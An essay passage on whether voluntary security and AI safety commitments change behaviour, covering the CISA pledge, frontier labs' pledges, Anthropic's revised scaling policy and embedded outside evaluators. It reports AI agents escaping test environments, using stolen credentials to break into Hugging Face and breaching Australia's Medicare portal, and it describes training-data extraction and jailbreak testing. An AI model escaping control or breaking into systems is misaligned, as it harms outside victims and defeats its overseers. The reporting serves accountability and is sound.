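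A company that signs the pledge therefore faces the most legal risk when it reports specific achievements, and almost none when it stays silent. CISA asked signers to publish their progress, but a cautious lawyer might well have advised them to publish as little as possible.

### Does liability change security practice?

The case for software liability rests mostly on theory, because US vendors have faced little of it. CrowdStrike improved how it releases updates, but it had already promised staged rollouts and more customer control over updates on July 24, 2024, five days after its outage and before investors, passengers or Delta sued. It may have foreseen lawsuits, but the prospect of losing customers gave it enough reason to change.

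Payment cards provide the clearest evidence that shifting losses can change security. In October 2015, the card networks changed who paid for counterfeit-card fraud in American shops. If a card had a chip that the shop couldn't read, the shop or its bank generally bore the loss, rather than the bank that issued the card. According to Visa, merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from about 390,000 just before the change to about 3.1 million at the end of 2018. Counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded fell by about three-quarters.

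Chip cards were spreading anyway, and criminals moved some of their fraud online, so the new rule does not explain the whole change. A shop could also solve its problem by buying a new terminal, whereas no single purchase makes a software vendor's code safe, and the vendor may find insurance or a better contract cheaper than rewriting old code.

August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, used a mathematical model to compare three policies: making vendors pay for customers' losses, making them pay for patch installation, and setting a minimum level of investment in security. Liability for losses does not benefit society in the short run, when vendors can't change how secure their product is. In the long run it can lead them to invest more, but only if *zero-day* attacks, which come before a patch exists, are rare enough. In that case, a government standard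 can work better. When zero-day attacks are common and patches are costly to install, the best policy in the model is to make vendors pay part of the installation cost.

The MOVEit thefts began as a zero-day attack, but CISA found that most break-ins in fiscal 2024 and 2025 came from criminals scanning for known flaws. That is closer to the situation where standards work better in the model. The answer could change if AI helps attackers find new flaws faster than vendors can patch them.

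Lawsuits can also reveal how a breach happened, but slowly. Two years after attackers stole data from Snowflake's customers, the parties to the resulting lawsuits were still fighting over evidence. According to Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*, a federal judge ordered Ticketmaster, one of those customers, to hand over material about its own investigation and security spending, and fined it $5,000 for abusing the evidence process. The CISA pledge gave outsiders no comparable way to get such information.

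### Do companies promise less when someone can sue them?

At the December 2024 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Garbarino warned that the government could lose companies' collaboration if it imposed requirements they couldn't meet. He gave no evidence, but the pledge's history provides some. Companies that feared backdoor regulation persuaded CISA to weaken the text, and hundreds then signed the weaker version.

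Companies also become less candid when an admission could be used against them. Some British device makers refused to take part in DSIT's survey because they were afraid to admit they didn't comply with the coming law. In the SolarWinds case, security executives told the court that the SEC's approach would discourage staff from writing frankly about weaknesses.

Research on financial forecasts provides a better test. In 1995 Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that a sample of more than 500 hardware, software and drug companies issued significantly more forecasts afterward. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies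 gave investors less information after investors sued them over their disclosures.

Together these studies make the worry credible, though a sales forecast differs from a security promise. A company can't control whether its forecast comes true, so it has good reason to stay quiet if it could be sued for being wrong. But it can usually check whether its products have default passwords before saying they don't. Legal risk should therefore discourage ambitious targets more than accurate descriptions of current practice.

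A law can reduce vendors' ability to avoid legal risk by staying silent if it requires them to disclose specific information. British device makers, for example, break the law if they don't say how long they will provide updates.

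## Have frontier AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

The largest AI companies have kept many of the promises they made in 2023 and 2024. They test models before release and have published safety frameworks, though there is less evidence that smaller signers have done the same. But in 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without a timely safety report. The most demanding promise, to stop if safeguards aren't ready, has also weakened. Anthropic withdrew its firm version of that promise in February 2026, although it delayed training a model that November.

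### What they promised, and by when

The White House commitments came first. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a copy of the announcement, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the seven companies that signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments covered testing, model security and what the companies would tell the public. The White House said the companies would start immediately but set no date by which they had to show results.

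The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. They therefore did not cover a company's next model if it only matched GPT-4. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the commitments to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Nine of them had already joined the White House commitments, and the other seven included xAI, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was later updated with additional signers. Each company had to state in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't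 keep the risks below that threshold, though each company set its own thresholds.

A third set of promises followed on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of fixing what the auditor finds (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The 2023 text did not include an outside audit. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

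### What 16 companies could show by the end of 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 signers, the researchers looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

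Two of the researchers independently scored every company, and each had to give a source and a quotation. They agreed in 363 of 480 cases (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. They disagreed partly because the commitments are vague. For example, one commitment is to work on "protecting children", but it doesn't specify from what.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

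| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities, using the company's own staff and outsiders | 35% | 2 |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% | 2 |
| Protect model weights | 17% | 0 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 14 |
| Publish models' capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% | 1 |
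| Research risks to society | 55% | 1 |
| Apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change | 35% | 0 |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The 17% average for protecting them is based on the score of zero reported for Palantir in the paper's text. The paper's charts show full marks for Palantir, which would raise the average to 23%. Either average would be the lowest in the table.

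A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, not that the company broke its promise. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company met each indicator on weights, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so it is the fairest test. A company that promised to publish and didn't has broken its commitment, unless it released no model that the commitments covered. Companies averaged 64% on this commitment. All 16 described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only five had published the results of safety evaluations.

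High scores can also be misleading. The 92% score for marking AI-generated content includes companies that make no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even where a company's other behavior worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

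Companies rated their own compliance more generously. Meta counted its public descriptions of its models as sharing information with other companies. Salesforce cited a program that pays people who find security flaws, but didn't say whether it covered the company's AI systems. Still, eight of the 16 companies had given some account, publicly or otherwise, of how they were meeting the commitments. That is half, compared with the roughly 6% of signers of CISA's pledge known to have reported, though the AI companies were fewer and far more closely watched.

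### Would they have done it anyway?

The study can't show what the commitments caused because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4, with help from outside experts, before releasing it in March 2023, and published a safety report the same day. That was four months before the White House announcement, so at least some of OpenAI's 25 points reflect what it was already doing.

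The scores also suggest a selection effect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The White House had also asked all 16 companies for much the same things, even though some hardly develop models and had few model weights to protect.

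A better test would score the same companies on what they had published by June 2023, then do the same for developers that did not make the commitments, such as xAI and Mistral AI. For future pledges, Wang and colleagues recommended the simpler step of having companies report after six months on what they had done for each commitment. These reports would help show whether the commitments had changed what the companies did.

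In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades for how safe a panel of outside experts thought eight companies' practices were. The panel used 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each. A company could get a poor grade even if it had kept every promise it made, because the panel was grading safety practices.

### Ten frameworks by the Seoul deadline

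Even before Seoul, signers had a mixed record on promises with deadlines. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

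Ten of the original 16 signers had published a safety framework by the February 2025 deadline, counting a draft from xAI. Mistral AI and Zhipu were among the six that had not, and none of the six was penalized.

The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published their safety frameworks in early February 2025, just before the summit. Six companies in three countries would be unlikely to finish at the same time without a shared deadline. As with the British rule on response times for device makers, behavior changed most where the promise was specific and anyone could check it.

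The Seoul commitments probably don't explain why the three best-known developers have frameworks. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, though it presumably knew the commitments were coming.

Publishing a framework also does not guarantee that a company will act on it. xAI's eight-page draft applied to models that the company had not started developing. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed the deadline in May 2025, and published one in August.

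### Models released before their safety reports

AI companies usually describe their safety tests in a "system card" or "model card" published with each major model. In 2025, three companies that had signed the Seoul commitments released prominent models without one.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | The first release was experimental |
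| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None of its own | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | An adviser said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

The most formal complaint came in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google's explanation that the model was "experimental" is weak, because an experimental model that the public can use poses much the same risks as a finished one. But the report did appear after 22 days, and its lateness doesn't show that Google skipped the tests.

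OpenAI has a better argument: in the White House commitments, it promised reports only for significant new models within their scope, and GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model. But the promise covers little, because OpenAI itself decides which of its models count.

xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so its duty came from Seoul, where signers promised openness about how they were applying their frameworks but set no date for reports on individual models. Staff at rival companies criticized the missing report publicly, which is unusual in this industry. It appeared six weeks after the model.

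A late report matters because outsiders can't tell when the company ran the tests. If the company publishes the report with the model, it must have already finished the tests described. If it publishes the report three or six weeks later, it could have run some of them after people were already using the model.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best case for studying what happens when a promise becomes hard to keep, because the company publishes every version with a list of changes. The original policy set "if-then" rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Until 2026, the policy also included a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented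 adequate safeguards".

Anthropic's policy seems to have changed the company's behavior. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the policy's third level, ASL-3, which included automatic filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". Its influence on the other two companies is plausible, although Google DeepMind took eight months and governments were asking for such policies by then.

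The changes listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also show the company loosening specific promises well before the big revision.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments after six months' worth of improvements to a model, instead of three; no more fixed tests | Frequent deadlines left too little time for better methods |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
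| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Misuse was likelier through tricking the model than stealing it |
| February 2026 | Promise to pause replaced by conditional ones; new public risk reports and safety goals | One company can't make the industry safe by stopping alone |
| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; the company must disclose that it has cut something from the public version | Some information was too sensitive to share widely |

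Each reason is defensible on its own. The May 2025 change is the most awkward because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first had to meet that standard.

In version 3.0, the February 2026 revision, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. For instance, it moved stronger protection of model weights against well-resourced attackers into its recommendations for the industry. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, both of which require it to have, or be about to have, a "highly capable" model.

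| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are as good |
| A rival is close behind, and its safety measures are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

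The policy doesn't spell out the last case, which is whatever the other two don't cover. A promise would burden Anthropic most in this case, which is also probably the most likely, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods normally make AI training nine times more effective over some period, so doubling the pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective over the same period. In July 2026 the company clarified that the definition excludes cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. AI could therefore do much of the company's research without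 triggering any promise to delay.

### Was that a broken promise?

Anthropic gave several reasons for the revision. It had expected clear signs when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed at later levels, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable governments' hackers.

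Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining those later levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That is a fair point, and critics who want companies to be honest about their plans should give Anthropic some credit for it.

The argument about competitors got more attention. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research, but it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

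Defenders add that the old policy was less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an Anthropic insider's personal views, says that the company always kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The author concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

Critics reply that the promise was valuable only because it gave this impression. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as applying only if every other company adopted a similar one, and argued that Anthropic could have written down that condition if it had intended it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken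 a commitment, and that some of them now consider such promises worthless.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, describes its authors' initial reaction as "rather negative". It confirms that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but stresses that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

It is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise than that it broke it, because it rewrote the policy before reaching the capability levels that would have required the hardest safeguards. The difference is small for anyone relying on the promise, since outsiders learn little more than a company's current intentions from a commitment it can cancel when keeping it starts to look burdensome. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks, with no exception for what rivals do.

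The goals that Anthropic introduced in the same revision are not binding, but some are easier to check than anything in the CISA pledge. In February 2026, the company set a goal that by January 1, 2027, it would be at least as good at finding ways around its own weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on October 6. Anthropic assessed its own performance, but it had published the goal and the deadline beforehand, so it couldn't decide afterward what counted as success.

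### OpenAI and Google already had exceptions

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on rivals before Anthropic did. Its original framework, from December 2023, sorted models by risk. It barred the release of any model that still scored "high" or "critical" after safeguards, and the further development of any that scored "critical". The April 2025 version allowed the company to "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

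OpenAI attached conditions to this exception. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would remain more protective than the rival. These conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that the framework tracks, because OpenAI thought its usage rules could handle it better.

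Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision was more openly conditional. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Its reason, similar to Anthropic's, was that protections at one company do little for society if the others lack them. In September, it expanded the framework to cover models that manipulate people or resist being shut down.

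By early 2026, none of the three best-known frameworks contained an unconditional promise to stop. Each company's argument is reasonable if its rivals' behavior is fixed, but if every company waits for the others, none of them has to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down on its own without regulators.

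### A delay that no promise required

In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down alone. Its chief executive announced several measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and some press accounts conflated them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. But the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) says that Anthropic delayed the start of a model's training from November to January, to make its weights more secure and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend).

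Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't good enough, and had limited its staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

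None of the conditions under which Anthropic had promised a delay seems to have applied. The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it leaves that decision entirely to the company. In February, Anthropic dropped a firm promise to pause, and nine months later it paused without one. Written promises can therefore be a poor guide to behavior, since a company may do more than it promised as well as less.

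Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but other pressures were strong. That summer several companies, including Anthropic, had found that their models had escaped from test environments and in some cases broken into real systems. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. We can't tell how much each of these contributed, just as we can't separate the effect of Snowflake's pledge from that of its breaches.

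The cost of the delay is also uncertain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the competition is, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the news. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or thought a reputation for caution would attract customers. Anthropic had not yet shown what it would do if the safeguards still weren't ready in January, though Amodei said it might extend the delay.

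Amodei explains such choices as a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company leads the others to adopt it. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had persuaded them to join Anthropic, after which those companies "become much more interested" in it. Voluntary measures could spread this way without a regulator, depending on what staff want rather than what customers can see, but his evidence is his own recollection.

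In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits. He also thinks that the "top" is still far too low, and that Anthropic speeds up the race it wants to make safer by competing to lead the field. He is less critical of the company's record, writing that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

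One of the new measures gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic will do without its rivals. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try its own waiting period of only 14 days.

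## Can outsiders find and publish failures at AI companies?

Outsiders can test any AI model that the public can use, and some have given the company a deadline before publishing, as security researchers do. But some of the worst recent failures involved models still in development, which outsiders couldn't test. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their offices to look for such problems. The evaluators can publish their conclusions, but the companies can remove some of the evidence before publication.

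### What a tester can find from outside

In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it stopped and began printing text from its training data, including real people's contact details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that they recovered more than 10,000 memorized passages for about $200 in usage fees. They told OpenAI at the end of August, waited 90 days and published in November, much as Project Zero does with software flaws.

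Outsiders could do this because anyone with an account could type the prompt and read the answer. Testers can check the same way whether a model gives dangerous instructions or obeys commands hidden in a web page.

Tests of AI models are often less conclusive than tests of ordinary software, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 tries on average. A tester who tries 100 times has a 90% chance of missing it, and would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The company has the same problem when it checks whether its fix worked.

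### What stays hidden

Outsiders can learn little from a public product about how the company trained the model, whether its staff use a stronger one, or how they respond to alarms from their monitoring. Companies have given some outsiders earlier access. For example, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4.

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is not enough, for three reasons. A model can do serious harm while only the company is using it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

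Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside a company, but it had a strong example. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information for a task. Apollo Research points out that tests of the final model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

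### Protection for people who test in good faith

AI companies' terms of service often forbid the prompts a tester needs to try. A tester who breaks the terms can lose their account and might face a lawsuit. Midjourney suspended the film artist Reid Southen while he was showing that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies make two promises. A *legal safe harbor* is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows the established rules for disclosing security flaws. A *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to close the accounts of people who do that research.

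The CISA pledge asked software makers not to take legal action against researchers who test their products in good faith, but it did not ask them to keep those researchers' accounts open. Account closures matter more in AI. A security researcher can often buy a program and test it at home, but most leading models run only on the company's servers, so closing a researcher's account ends the research.

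Longpre and colleagues were also concerned about who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had left that decision "at the sole discretion" of the company, so a company embarrassed by a finding could withdraw its protection from the person who found it.

In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a different group of colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programs that accept reports of more than security flaws, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The same trick often works on several companies' models and on the products that other firms build with them, so someone who tells only one developer may leave the rest exposed. CERT/CC has long passed reports about ordinary software to the vendors affected.

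Several AI companies pay outsiders who report flaws, but their reward programs have tended to exclude or restrict failures specific to AI. When OpenAI started its program in April 2023, it paid for security holes in its systems but not for prompts that made a model say something harmful. Google's AI program of October 2025 likewise offered no reward for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic began paying for jailbreaks in August 2024, but it started with invited testers and sought jailbreaks that worked across many topics.

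These limits are partly practical, since anyone can get a model to give an offensive answer and a company could receive more reports than it can handle. But if a tester finds a less dramatic failure, such as a model that gives worse medical advice to some patients, nobody may be obliged to respond.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Arrangements made in late 2026 let a few outsiders see much more. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive promised to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

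Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Six METR staff have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models. Anthropic says it withholds the design because METR also works with rival companies, a leak would be damaging, and the information is rarely relevant to risk. A contract binds the six, and they work separately from the rest of METR.

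OpenAI followed on November 16 with a pilot involving four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's team of six will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, testing and internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation.

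| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, with three main exclusions | Limited to a scope agreed with each group |
| Length | Described as ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in set categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
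| Right to describe the limits | METR can disclose what access it had | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

The terms of OpenAI's pilot are weaker than what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought OpenAI had chosen credible groups and deserved credit for acting voluntarily. He thought the pilot plausibly satisfied the White House accord, as OpenAI claimed, but did not satisfy Altman's pledge. He hoped OpenAI would use it as a step toward fuller access.

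Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest see only what Anthropic selects and need its approval to publish. All its evaluators except METR were still at early stages, with less information and weaker rights than METR had. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on chemical and biological risks under such terms. Anthropic gave SecureBio the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 questions over two months, but Anthropic could have blocked the review.

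### How much of the evidence reaches the public

Inside access has already let outsiders find problems that nobody could have found through a public product. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

A METR review published on October 20 also showed how much a public report can leave out. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its wishes was low. METR agreed, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. According to Akinai, the unredacted report led METR to rate some risks higher, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the omitted items.

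METR wrote that review under older terms, which let Anthropic veto it or cut any part, but Anthropic made no cuts. Two weeks later, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the set categories in its October announcement.

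Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the evidence would also help readers judge whether Anthropic is moving too fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what readers of a public version can miss. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's promises to delay depend partly on whether automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. A speedup in one company's research is not exactly the same measure, but a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away.

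METR could at least tell readers that information was missing, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could state that the companies had cut nothing important to its conclusions, except where marked in the text. Readers can't check such a statement, but it is far more useful to them than a CISA signer saying nothing.

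Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that the missing evidence matters more in AI than it might in an established kind of audit. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An evaluator's conclusion therefore depends heavily on judgment, and other experts need the evidence to challenge it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the Anthropic arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (quoted in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

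### Who pays, and who can end it

METR runs on donations, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it would risk losing a growing line of business if its reports upset the companies it evaluates.

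Social ties can also create conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But few people can do outside evaluations of AI, and many of them know each other, so a similarly strict rule for AI evaluators could leave nobody qualified.

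Gyges also argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He wrote a month before the company announced its terms, but the objection still applies. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic describes its own arrangement as voluntary, so it can presumably decline to renew it. OpenAI's pilots expire within months unless the company agrees to extend them.

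An evaluator can still penalize a company by announcing that the company has reduced or ended its access. That is a stronger penalty than the CISA pledge had, because someone would notice. But an evaluator that wants to keep working with the company has a reason to save that threat for serious disputes.

### OpenAI's incidents and the Medicare portal

Outsiders mostly learn about failures inside AI companies when the companies disclose them. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This is more candid than most software vendors have been about their failures. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when, so we can't tell from the count how many incidents it had, or whether it had more than a rival that published none.

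In one case, an outside victim needed to know about the failure sooner. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

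Those three months are about as long as Project Zero's normal deadline, but telling the victim privately would not have helped attackers. The Australian government needed the information to check its systems and decide whether to warn patients. OpenAI may not have recognized the breach immediately, so it didn't necessarily withhold the news the whole time. Even so, Australia had to rely on OpenAI to come forward, because OpenAI had most of the relevant evidence. The next section covers laws that set deadlines for such reports.

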